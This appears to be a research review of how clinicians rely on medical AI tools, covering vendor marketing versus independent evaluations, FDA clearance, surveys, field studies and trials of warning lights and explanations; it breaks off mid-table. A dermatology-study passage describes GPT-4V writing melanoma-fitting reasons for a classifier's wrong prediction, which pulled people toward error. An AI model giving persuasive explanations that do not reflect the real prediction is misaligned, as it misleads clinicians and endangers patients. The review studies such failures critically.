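OpenEvidence is a language-model assistant that answers clinicians' questions and cites medical literature. Much of its promotion concerns its popularity. In a July 2026 press release, the company announced that physicians in NOHARM, a Stanford-Harvard study, had chosen it more often than all other external AI chatbots combined (OpenEvidence, 2026). The company also says that more than 40% of US physicians use it daily. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* says that survey data support this figure, but that no published method defines "daily use" or explains how it was sampled.

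Eight days after that press release, AMBOSS, a competitor, used the same study to advertise its own assistant. Its *Independent benchmark* (2026) announced that AMBOSS had ranked first in NOHARM, ahead of OpenEvidence. Both announcements could be true, because OpenEvidence reported which tool physicians picked and AMBOSS reported how well the tools performed. If AMBOSS describes its ranking correctly, a physician who took popularity as a sign of accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion from this study.

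Two other evaluations from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about accuracy. In *Nature Medicine*, a team at NYU Langone Health compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical assistant, with three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The general-purpose models did better on examination questions, on the HealthBench set of health conversations, and on 100 real questions from physicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) objected that most evaluations use hypothetical or examination-style questions, and had specialists grade answers to questions from practice instead. According to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post by iatroX, another vendor, 149 physicians graded answers to 620 questions and put OpenEvidence ahead on accuracy, usefulness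 and the quality of its sources.

The choice of questions could explain much of the disagreement. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* points out that OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, also created HealthBench, and that general-purpose models may have been trained on medical examination questions. Feng's questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who may have learned to ask it the kinds of question it answers well. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not on the NYU team for either project, told JMIR that the comparison on real questions was the most compelling part of the *Nature Medicine* study, though that comparison used only 100 questions.

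OpenEvidence replied on X that the NYU authors had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its software so they could build a competing product, and had published the paper after the company refused. If so, they should have disclosed it, but a conflict of interest does not show that the scores were wrong.

*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 references that the tool gave for 150 questions and confirmed none as fabricated. It did not test whether the references supported the answers. A busy physician is also unlikely to test this, with about 33 references per question. In Chanda's experiment, many physicians gave up correct diagnoses when a source seemed to support a wrong one. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, found the tool strongest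 on questions that guidelines answer and less consistent on complex cases. None of these evaluations measured how often physicians accept the tool's wrong answers.

### Marketing compared with regulatory clearance

These products attracted attention partly because something went wrong or competitors disagreed, so they cannot show how often vendors exaggerate. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared marketing with FDA clearance more systematically, across 119 software-heavy devices cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. For 15 of them (12.6%), the company's website advertised AI or used related terms, although neither the clearance summary nor the FDA's list of AI devices identified the device as using AI. Another eight (6.7%) were marketed with words that hinted at AI, such as "smart".

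The overall rate understates the problem because 52 of the 119 devices had no mention of AI in either their marketing or their clearance summaries. Of the 67 devices whose marketing claimed or suggested AI, 23 (34%) lacked a matching summary. But a mismatch does not show that a device is inaccurate. The summaries had no standard format, so a company may have left AI out, and Clark and colleagues counted even the word "algorithm" as AI-related language. They say they were not trying to show that the products were unsafe.

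Vendors' own statements of what a product is for can also be confusing, which makes it hard for radiologists to judge how much weight to give its output. *How AI should be used in radiology* covers 139 such statements for commercial products. Of these, 56 included disclaimers, and in 13 of those the disclaimer appeared to contradict the claim. For example, the maker of one chest-scan tool said it helped users confirm whether lesions were present, then stated that it did not directly generate any potential findings.

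Clearance often rests on little published evidence. Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examines summaries for 691 devices. Only 47% gave the number of patients or samples tested, and only six reported a randomised trial. By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, only three of which had been tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A clinician who takes clearance as proof that a tool helps patients is usually assuming more than the company had to show.

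None of these projects compared advertised accuracy with independent results across a large sample of products. That comparison would show how much a hospital should lower a vendor's figure to get a realistic estimate. The two versions of Epic's model suggest that no fixed adjustment would work, since the company's figure was far too high for the first version and about right for the second.

### Buying a product and believing its advice

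Promotion may well have helped sell these products, but that does not mean it made clinicians accept bad advice. CAD spread after insurers paid more for it. Jupiter bought Watson partly for publicity, and Jupiter's doctors kept making their own decisions. In both cases, the purchase did not depend on clinicians believing the product's advice.

Watson is the most useful comparison because hospitals with very different staff bought the same heavily advertised product. Danish oncologists rejected it, Florida oncologists used it as background, and generalists in Mongolia almost always followed it. The doctors' expertise explains this pattern better than IBM's advertising does. But the hospitals also differed in wealth, language and local guidelines, and nobody measured how much of the advertising each group of doctors had seen.

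Of these histories, only mammography's includes measured harm that fits uncritical acceptance. Women at the facilities Fenton studied had more biopsies without a clear gain in cancers found, and some radiologists may have missed cancers that CAD had not marked. Researchers measured these effects across many patients and did not trace any single mistake to a radiologist's trust in the software. CAD might also have had the same effects without advertising.

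Clinicians readily dismiss CAD marks and sepsis alerts, but that is little reason to expect them to be as skeptical of language-model assistants. Both older products were wrong so often, and so visibly, that users soon had reason to doubt them. An assistant that gives mostly good answers, each with genuine references, gives users far fewer reasons for doubt. If its maker has overstated its accuracy, a physician may need to see many more cases to find out.

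## Surveys, interviews and records of use in hospitals

Product histories reveal little about how clinicians treat AI tools in everyday work. Surveys and interviews provide more direct evidence, but they rely on clinicians' own accounts of why they trust a tool. Hospital records show what clinicians did, but usually not whether the advice was right. In the most informative field studies, researchers later established the right answer, but very few such studies exist.

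### What clinicians say earns their trust

BoneXpert, on sale since 2009, estimates how mature a child's bones are from an X-ray of the hand. Its maker, the Danish company Visiana, designed it to replace the radiologist's estimate. For *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (2022), Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 282 European radiologists whose departments already used it, and 97 replied. When asked what mattered most for their trust, 71% chose performance data and the publications behind them, 48% regulatory clearance, and 46% the automatic rejection of doubtful images. About 40% chose the tool's use in many other hospitals, and about 20% support from the vendor.

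These answers come from satisfied customers, 99% of whom would recommend the product. Two of the four authors work for Visiana. The top option began with the words "The good performance data", and a radiologist could choose published evidence without having read any of it.

Only about 15 of the 97 respondents said their own department's testing of BoneXpert was important to their trust. They made up 20% of the respondents who had not fully handed bone-age rating over to the software, but 6% of those who had. Testing a tool may show radiologists where it fails and give them a reason to keep looking at the images. Or cautious departments may both test their tools and review the images. The link may also be due to chance. It was the only significant result among seven comparisons, and if none of the seven differences were real, at least one result this strong would still appear about one time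 in eight.

Most respondents relied on BoneXpert to estimate bone age but still looked at the X-ray themselves. Forty percent said they never overrode its estimate, and another 43% did so in fewer than one case in 20. Yet only 17% had stopped looking at the image, and 60% said they needed to check it for signs of disease. This is what Lee and See call specific trust. Never overriding the estimate may be reasonable, because Thodberg and colleagues report that the software comes closer to the average of six human raters than a single rater does. The survey did not establish whether the estimates that radiologists accepted or overrode were correct.

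The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) was much larger and covered AI in general. It surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question, 88% said that validation by a trusted body, with monitoring afterwards, was important for adopting a tool. 48% said the same of a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty, and 44% said it of knowing other physicians who used the tool. Only 14% wanted AI companies to provide their training.

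These answers suggest that evidence influences physicians about twice as much as a tool's popularity among colleagues, but they may be unreliable, because doctors know that evidence is the respectable answer and people are often poor judges of what persuades them. OpenEvidence advertises how many physicians use it, so at least one vendor seems to expect popularity to persuade doctors.

In the survey, 72% of physicians had at least one of 17 AI applications in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The summary says that over 80% currently use AI professionally, but that figure includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The detailed results describe the combined 81% as "awareness or use". The most common application was summarising research and standards of care (39%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, so most of these physicians' experience of AI does not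 involve advice about a particular patient.

Seventy-six percent of physicians said AI tools gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023, but 88% were at least mildly concerned that AI would cause a loss of skills. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned about this happening to students and residents, 40% to colleagues, and 28% to themselves. Because those colleagues are also physicians, physicians as a group can't be at lower risk than their colleagues, so some are probably underestimating their own risk.

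### Trust passed on to the institution

Physicians who want a tool validated usually expect someone else to do it. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and found that the participants largely delegated trust and accountability to institutions. The clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output in their own workflow, while the experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures. Some clinicians learned how systems behaved by trying them out. They also reported having little legal or organisational support when an output was wrong or uncertain.

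Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is. Delegation is sensible if the hospital has tested the tool locally. But if the hospital has relied on the regulator or the vendor, everyone in the chain may have a reason to trust a tool that nobody has tested locally, as seems to have happened at some hospitals with the Epic Sepsis Model.

Other clinicians say they do the checking themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general-practice trainees in Germany typically said they worked out their own diagnoses first and then consulted a language model for a second opinion. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Sánchez would call this calibrated reliance. But clinicians who form a view first may still abandon it. The physicians in Chanda's experiment also answered first, and they gave up many of their right answers.

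### What changes over years of use

A single survey cannot show whether clinicians become more or less careful over time. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, sorted the findings of 67 papers by how long each hospital had been using its system. During the first six months, clinicians rarely raised concerns about the accuracy of the data behind the recommendations. Such concerns became more common between seven and 12 months, when clinicians also reported understanding the systems better. After two to five years, studies of insulin, antibiotic and chemotherapy systems found that clinicians combined the advice with their own judgement and rejected recommendations that did not fit. Clinicians using the chemotherapy system had become more watchful of what it did automatically.

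Newton and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity helps clinicians see a system's limits. It is the best evidence that long experience makes clinicians more discerning, but it has several weaknesses.

The papers mostly describe different systems at different ages. Hospitals drop tools that staff dislike, as UC Davis dropped BioButton after about a year, so a system still running after five years is probably better than average. Clinicians' attitudes may therefore appear to have matured only because the poor systems are gone. Only five sets of results cover systems in use for two to five years, compared with 33 for the first six months of use.

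The insulin, antibiotic and chemotherapy systems also all followed explicit rules or guidelines. A doctor who knows the guideline can often see why such a system recommended a dose and where the rule does not suit her patient. She usually cannot do this with a machine-learning model. Only 13 of the 67 papers studied systems based purely on machine learning or similar methods.

Rejecting advice that conflicts with one's own judgement is different from rejecting wrong advice, because an overconfident doctor will often reject conflicting advice even when it is right. About half of the papers used surveys and a third used interviews, but only 19% analysed system data. Clinicians can say in an interview that they override a system, but not which wrong recommendations they accepted without noticing.

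The review also found that reports of both benefits and harms became rare after the first year. Newton and colleagues suggest that a system "disappears from view" as it becomes routine, or that few researchers evaluated its effects for that long. The finding also fits the opposite interpretation, that clinicians became complacent. Clinicians who no longer monitor a system would have little to say about its results.

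None of the papers examined how newly arrived clinicians adopt a system their colleagues already use. A new resident may copy the trust of colleagues who have watched a tool for years, but lack the experience that taught those colleagues when to doubt it.

### Wrong heart readings in Swedish primary care

Computers have interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs) for more than 30 years, so this is probably the most familiar kind of machine advice in medicine. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) examined 988 patients from 31 health centres in one Swedish region. Over about six months, software had read these patients' ECGs as showing one of the two rhythm disorders. Three experts established the true rhythm, and the researchers then searched the records to see what the primary-care physician had concluded.

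The software was wrong about 89 of the 988 patients (9%). The records contained a physician's interpretation for 77 of these, and in 36 (47%) the physician had accepted the wrong reading. Twelve patients started blood thinners they did not need. The records showed no major bleeds among them, and five later received a correct diagnosis.

The average health centre would have seen about 32 such readings in the period, three of them wrong, and each physician would have seen fewer. The software would have seemed right to her nearly every time, especially since she might never hear about an error she had accepted. It was also much less reliable for atrial flutter, with 34% of readings wrong, than for atrial fibrillation, with 7% wrong. Only 80 of the 988 readings mentioned flutter, so a physician could hardly have discovered this from her own cases.

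A log of how often physicians accepted the tool's readings would not have revealed the problem. Lindow and colleagues did not check how often physicians accepted the 899 correct readings. If physicians accepted all of them, the overall acceptance rate would have been about 96%, which would look like well-founded trust in a tool that is right 91% of the time.

The 47% measures harm that got through, but not how much of it the software caused. Some of the false readings were hard to detect, and the physicians might have misread those ECGs unaided. Lindow and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues that gives some idea of the software's effect. When the computer was wrong, medical residents read 48% of ECGs correctly with its interpretation and 57% without it. When it was right, they read 68% correctly with it and 53% without. If the Swedish physicians resembled these residents,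 they would have made most of their mistakes without the software too.

Physicians with more expertise corrected more of the wrong readings here too. In two studies that Lindow and colleagues cite, hospital physicians left only 15% to 24% uncorrected. In nine of the Swedish cases, the primary-care physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the reading every time. But those primary-care physicians must already have had some doubt, since a physician who trusts the reading has no reason to ask.

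### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Some hospitals now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician can send, edit or discard. These drafts often contain medical advice, so sending one unread carries risks similar to those of accepting a wrong diagnosis.

Clinicians discard most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses software logs from 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes low use in live pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

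Clinicians may not read the drafts critically, even though they use few of them. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, as reported in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians left two-thirds of the erroneous drafts uncorrected, and only one physician addressed all four.

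Ninety percent of the 20 physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only two did not agree that the drafts were trustworthy, so at least 11 of those who missed any given error said they trusted the drafts. This does not prove that trust caused the misses, because a physician who overlooked the errors saw 18 apparently good drafts and may have rated them highly for that reason.

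The New York logs and the Baltimore simulation are compatible if clinicians discard drafts mainly for being too long or badly phrased, and read the rest quickly. Nobody seems to have tested this by checking the drafts that clinicians sent. In the simulation, as in other experiments, no patient was waiting for the answer, but a physician with a full inbox may have less time to read each draft.

### An accurate tool that physicians stopped opening

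A good record was not enough to keep clinicians using SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several language models. A hospital tried it for four weeks in one of two parallel emergency units. The trial covered 1,138 patients and was published in *Nature Medicine*; *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises it. Use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, although expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

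Use also fell within each shift, with the odds that a physician would open the software dropping by 28% every hour. A physician with a 70% chance of opening it at the start would have about a 39% chance after four hours and a 14% chance after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the physicians may also have been busier later in the shift or had simpler decisions left to make. The odds that they would use the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they opened it when they expected it to help.

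The physicians may have been sensible to give up on the software. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so it had no visible effect on how long they stayed. Physicians can believe that a tool gives good advice and still decide that it isn't worth the time.

Time pressure had a different effect in Rosbach's experiment, where pathology experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had to hurry. The results may differ because the pathology experts had the estimate in front of them, so ignoring it took effort, whereas the emergency physicians had to open the software to get any advice. A hurried clinician may therefore under-use an optional tool and over-rely on one whose output is always on the screen. Hospitals that respond to low use by displaying the advice automatically could cause over-reliance instead.

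Like SHAKED, other decision support systems have had low use. Newton and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 groups from earlier studies, in which clinicians' uptake of decision support averaged 34.2%. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues suggest in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (2022) that low uptake may help explain why these systems often fail to improve the outcomes they target.

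### Colonoscopy without the AI

Clinicians can reject wrong advice only if they can still judge the case themselves. The best-known evidence that AI might weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the live video. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

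The software helps while it is running. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which it raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. A 2025 study compared examinations performed without AI before and after AI had become routine. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in about every 17.

A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the doctors lost skill, though many people read this result that way. Anything else that changed over the same period, such as heavier workloads or healthier patients, could have lowered the rate. Once the AI was available, doctors might also have used it for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, leaving the others to be examined without it. In the two trials, the rates without AI were 20 percentage points apart, so differences between patients and doctors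 can easily produce a gap of six points. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs further study.

Even if routine AI use did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively when the marks are missing, but recover after a few weeks without them, as people in the flight-simulation experiments partly did once the automation was off.

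To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly choose which hospitals get the AI first and which get it later. Doctors at all the hospitals would regularly search the same recorded colonoscopies without AI. If only the doctors who used the AI got worse at this, differences between patients could not be the reason. Testing those doctors again after a month without AI would show whether they recovered.

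A real loss of skill would also distort the measures of reliance. A doctor whose own judgement has declined will be right less often before she sees the advice, so fewer of her mistakes will count as over-reliance. Her relative self-reliance (RSR) could stay the same, or even improve, while she misses more disease. To detect this, hospitals need to test clinicians without the AI from time to time.

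### Why acceptance might rise

None of these field studies combined a measure of clinicians' trust, a log of the same clinicians' decisions and a check on whether those decisions were right. Biro's simulation had all three, and the physicians in it trusted drafts whose errors they had mostly missed. Hospitals usually have only the log of decisions, so they may mistake rising acceptance for a sign that staff have learned to trust a good tool.

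Rising acceptance has at least three possible causes. Clinicians may have learned to recognise good advice. The software may have improved, as in New York, where use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after refinements to the model's instructions. Or clinicians may be checking the advice less. In the invented example below, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations a year, and acceptance rises from 80% to 84% in every case.

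| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 720 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 80% |
| Second year, if clinicians have learned | 780 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 84% |
| Second year, if the software has improved | 792 of 880 | 48 of 120 | 84% |
| Second year, if clinicians check less | 730 of 800 | 110 of 200 | 84% |

The log is identical in all three of these second years, but patients are safer in two of them and less safe in the third, where clinicians accept 30 more wrong recommendations than before.

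Acceptance rates can also rise because clinicians use a tool less. If emergency physicians open it only for decisions they want help with, they will probably accept a larger share of the recommendations they see. A hospital that counted only opened recommendations would then record rising acceptance even as its staff stopped using the tool.

To find out which explanation is right, the hospital has to establish the correct answer in a sample of cases from each year. Suppose clinicians are checking less, so that they accept 55% of wrong recommendations instead of 40%, and the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong rises from 10% to 13%. If the hospital reviewed only accepted recommendations, it would need about 1,700 from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it sampled all recommendations, including rejected ones, it could compare how often clinicians accepted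 wrong advice, and about 850 from each year would be enough. Recording the software version and whether the clinician opened the scan or the laboratory results takes much less work, and would show whether an update or a decline in checking coincided with the rise.

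## Trials of ways to match trust to accuracy

A general warning about AI errors can lower a clinician's accuracy, as in the earlier example of 100 cases, because she rejects more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. A good remedy makes clinicians reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more correct advice. Trials that report only average accuracy may not show whether clinicians improved at one and got worse at the other.

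General teaching about AI is not enough, since the Lahore physicians did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training. Most remedies tested in trials change what clinicians see or when they see it.

### A warning light beside each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues tested a behavioural nudge, which changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to choose. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to evaluate six written cases with or without the nudge. All the physicians could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, but the researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

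The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and gave each recommendation a numeric rating and a coloured light. According to Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if the test accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 would average 85 and turn the light red.

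Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point loss that flawed advice caused in the earlier Lahore trial, although the two trials used different models and different physicians. Physicians in both trials could ignore the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it in the earlier trial. If the same share consulted it in this trial, and the nudge affected only them, it raised their scores by about 11 points.

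The 7.6 points are an average over three flawed recommendations and three sound ones, so very different changes in behaviour could produce the same figure, as two hypothetical patterns show.

| | Change when advice is flawed | Change when advice is sound | Average if half the advice is flawed | Average if 1 in 20 recommendations is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians spot more errors | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
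| Physicians doubt all advice more | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

The trial's average would be the same in both cases, but the second pattern would make diagnoses worse in a hospital where only one recommendation in 20 is flawed. The effect on sound advice therefore matters more in practice than it did in the trial.

Physicians saw both parts of the nudge together, so we cannot tell from the comparison which part worked. The light is more likely to be the cause, because the GPs in Pálfi's study hardly changed how much they relied on the advice when they read a general accuracy figure.

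The light may also work less well on errors that a model makes itself. The researchers inserted the errors, so the three models were rating mistakes that none of them had made. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might share them, so all three could give high confidence ratings to the same wrong answer.

A light can also turn red beside right answers. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician and the AI disagreed in 29. The AI was right in 22 of these and the clinician in seven. Suppose the light turns red on five of the AI's seven wrong recommendations and on four of its 22 right ones. If the clinician accepts the AI's answer except when the light is red, she scores 63 + 18 + 5 = 86. Her actual score was 82, and she would get 85 by accepting every answer. If the light turns red on eight of the right recommendations instead of four,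 her score is 82 again.

Rejecting all advice marked with a red light works better than accepting all advice only if, when the clinician and the AI disagree, the light marks more wrong AI answers than right ones. This becomes harder as the AI makes fewer mistakes. A red light is more useful as a prompt to look again, because a false warning then leads the clinician to spend a few minutes rechecking rather than to reject a correct diagnosis.

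### The tool's record on similar patients

Another case-specific cue is the AI's performance on similar past cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026; first author Nikolos Gurney) describes a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

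The paper gives advice about physicians, but its abstract does not identify the 272 participants as clinicians. Physicians might benefit less because they can already recognise some unusual patients, or more because they know what to check after a warning. The benefit when the AI was confidently wrong suggests that participants rejected more wrong advice, but an overall improvement in decisions does not show how much correct advice they also rejected.

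This kind of cue would help with the hypothetical tool that was much less accurate in rare cases. A clinician who saw "68% accurate" beside a recommendation would know to check it, even if she had not recognised the case as rare.

To show such a figure, a hospital needs a store of past recommendations with confirmed diagnoses and a rule for deciding which patients are similar. A figure based on few cases is imprecise. If the tool was right in 15 of the 20 most similar cases, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. Including more patients would narrow this range, but the extra patients would resemble the current one less. The software can also match patients only on what their records contain, so it would miss a drug that a patient takes if nobody had entered it.

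Participants in the study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. Wang and colleagues suggest that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation. If so, a hospital that judged such a cue by asking staff whether they understood the tool could wrongly conclude that the cue had failed.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it. Making her commit to her own answer first should protect her independent judgement but may also make her slower to accept a correction.

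In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared showing 70 US physicians an AI's analysis before or after they gave their own. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, and criticise both. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered using conventional resources, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

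Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the AI as a second opinion, and 85% when they used it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

This advantage does not show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI scored 87% on its own, so anything that led physicians to adopt its answers would tend to raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors and did not report separate results for wrong advice. In the second-opinion group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, or about one case in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the case, because the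 75% score came from the same physicians' first attempt.

The second opinion was also less independent than it seemed, because the AI received the physician's answers before writing its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician could take this agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating her own answers. Software could avoid this by completing the AI's analysis before it receives her answers and showing it to her after she has given them.

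Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly varied when participants saw an AI's prediction. The study had 623 members of the public judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. The AI was right in about 80% of cases. Each participant either answered alone and then saw the AI's prediction, or saw the prediction first and then reconsidered the case without it. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

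Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians decide first, because more participants seemed to defer to the AI when its prediction came first. Among physicians who also saw a language model's explanation, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction came first. But the researchers classed participants as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, and physicians' unaided first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so a physician who ignored the AI would have had about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing every case the AI got wrong. The measure therefore partly reflects how hard the cases were.

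Delaying the advice may make it less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on older diagnostic aids in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came later. Answering before seeing the advice also did not fully protect the physicians in Chanda's experiment.

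Whether clinicians should answer before or after seeing the tool's answer probably depends on the tool. If it is much more accurate than the clinician, showing its answer first may prevent more mistakes than it causes. If the two are similarly accurate but make different mistakes, the clinician's independent answer is more useful. Asking for that answer first does not have to take long. Everett's second-opinion group averaged 57 seconds more per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking first also gives the hospital the initial answers it needs to calculate RAIR and RSR.

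### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, as BoneXpert does when it rejects doubtful X-rays. Clinicians cannot follow wrong advice they never see, but they also miss any correct advice the software withholds.

If the software in the 100-case example hid the nine red-light recommendations, five of them wrong and four right, a clinician who accepts everything would get 86 cases right instead of 85. The clinician in the example would get about 81 right instead of 82, because she would have rejected most of the five wrong recommendations anyway and now loses corrections she would have accepted. Withholding advice therefore helps most where clinicians accept nearly everything.

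Withholding some of the AI's advice would help her if it also changed how she treated the rest. The AI is right in 22 of the original 29 disagreements (76%), but in 18 of the 20 that the software still shows (90%). If she knew this and accepted the AI's advice in all 20, she would score 86.

However, a radiologist who sees an empty screen may assume that the tool found nothing on the scan, when it gave no answer because its confidence was too low. Software that withholds advice should therefore display a message saying that it has given no answer.

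A hospital may also want to withhold advice at random, to keep clinicians in practice and find out how well they do without the AI. The clinician in the example scores 12 percentage points higher with advice, so she would give, on average, 12 fewer right answers per 100 cases in which it was withheld. The hospital could get the same information by asking her to answer first in a random sample of cases and then showing her the advice, so that she could still correct her errors.

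### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

An explanation should let a clinician reject a wrong answer by finding the fault in the reasoning. This works only if wrong answers tend to come with worse reasons than right ones.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the explanation for an AI's prediction often comes from a second model and may not reflect what the first model computed. They would rather have experts test the predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. In Xu's experiment, an image classifier made each prediction, and GPT-4V, a separate language model that can interpret images, wrote reasons for it. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole in terms that fitted melanoma.

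These explanations made members of the public follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the language model's explanation and by 8.6 points with only the prediction and its confidence score. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 and 14.6 points respectively. The explanation therefore added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so it would raise average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But higher average accuracy could still mean more harm, because a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless visit to a doctor.

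The physicians in the study seemed to resist wrong advice, with or without explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which says the study was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, presents this as the good news in the results. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, more cautiously says that the effect fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

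The caution is justified, because the test could detect that the AI had misled a physician only if the physician's first answer was right, and few were. Only about half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI. If 11.5% of their first answers were right on the cases where the AI was wrong, they gave about 22 right answers in total, or five or six for each of the four kinds of explanation. In the same task, 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is stronger evidence that expertise helps.

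Explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the basic prediction did. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the language model's explanation and 25.8 with the basic prediction, a difference that could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the explanation were better at knowing when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanation and 0.08 without AI. In practice, a physician who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, but the experiment allowed neither.

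The format of an explanation can matter too. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's first suggestion. The ranges reflect whether the explanation was right.

| Output | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
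|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
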